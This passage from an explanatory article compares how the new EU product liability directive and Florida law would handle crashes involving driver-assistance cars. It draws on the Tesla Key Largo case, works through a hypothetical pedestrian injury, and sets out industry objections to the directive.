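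The second step might have changed the Key Largo case. The judge refused to declare the car defective over Tesla's missing recording because she was not persuaded that Tesla had acted wilfully. The directive's text does not require the claimant to show that a failure to disclose was deliberate. But Tesla eventually admitted to having the recording, so a European court would have had to decide whether late disclosure counts as a failure to disclose.

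### One crash under both systems

Suppose a woman buys a new car with Level 2 driver assistance in 2027. On an unlit road she looks down at her phone, and the car runs through a T-junction and injures a pedestrian, whose losses come to 1 million euros or dollars. The manufacturer correctly announces that the driver was not paying attention. The car's logs show that its software detected the pedestrian three seconds before impact but gave no warning.

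In an EU country, the pedestrian could use the police report and the driver's statement to show that a claim is plausible, then ask for the logs. If the manufacturer produces them, the pedestrian still has to prove a defect. The missing warning might be an obvious malfunction, or the company might have designed the system that way. If it was designed that way, the court would ask whether the car was as safe as people are entitled to expect, given how the company presented it and how drivers could foreseeably misuse it. The manufacturer might reply that a warning three seconds before impact would not have helped a driver who was looking at her phone.

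If the pedestrian wins, the manufacturer owes the full €1 million, because the driver's fault does not reduce what it owes to other people. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from the driver. If the driver herself had been hurt, the court could have reduced or refused her compensation because of her fault.

In Florida, the pedestrian would sue for design defect and failure to warn. American rules on exchanging evidence are usually broader than European ones, so the logs might be easier to get, provided the manufacturer searches for them properly. But no general presumption would help the pedestrian prove the defect, and the pedestrian could not use an NTSB finding on the cause. If a jury put 70% of the fault on the driver, the manufacturer would owe only $300,000 of the $1 million in damages, and the pedestrian would have to seek the rest from the driver, who may not have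 it. Under a 2023 change to Florida law, an injured driver who was more than half to blame would usually get nothing.

The American claim could still be worth far more, because a jury may add punitive damages, which the directive does not provide for. A European judgment is therefore less likely to deter a large company, even when it covers the victim's whole loss.

In Europe, the driver's insurer would often pay the pedestrian first, since motor insurance is compulsory. The insurer could then bring a claim against the manufacturer. Insurers have experts and handle enough crashes to notice a pattern, so they may use the directive more effectively than victims do.

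### Industry's objections

Industry groups opposed much of the directive. They argued that the presumptions nearly reverse the burden of proof, that disclosure could expose source code, and that developers would face higher insurance costs and release fewer products. In the Key Largo appeal, the US Chamber of Commerce has made a similar argument about innovation.

The directive's defenders reply that claimants must first show their claim is plausible, and that the company can rebut every presumption. They also say the old rules required victims to prove a fault inside a system that only the manufacturer could examine. The Toyota litigation supports this second point. Michael Barr's team needed many months with the source code to show how the throttle software could fail, and even then could not identify the specific defect behind the crash.

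Industry has a stronger case when it argues that the directive creates uncertainty. The directive does not define exactly when proof becomes excessively difficult or how likely a defect has to be, so courts in 27 countries may interpret these tests differently. In most of the EU, manufacturers can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defence in some circumstances.

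Tesla argued in its challenge to the Key Largo verdict that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", Claims Journal reported. The directive comes closer than Florida law to making carmakers insure bystanders, because a manufacturer that is only partly responsible can owe the full damages. But the manufacturer owes nothing unless the court first finds or presumes a defect, and if it owed only its share, an innocent pedestrian would bear the risk that the driver cannot pay.

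No court has applied the new rules yet. They cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so most Teslas now on European roads will stay under the 1985 directive, even if they crash years from now.
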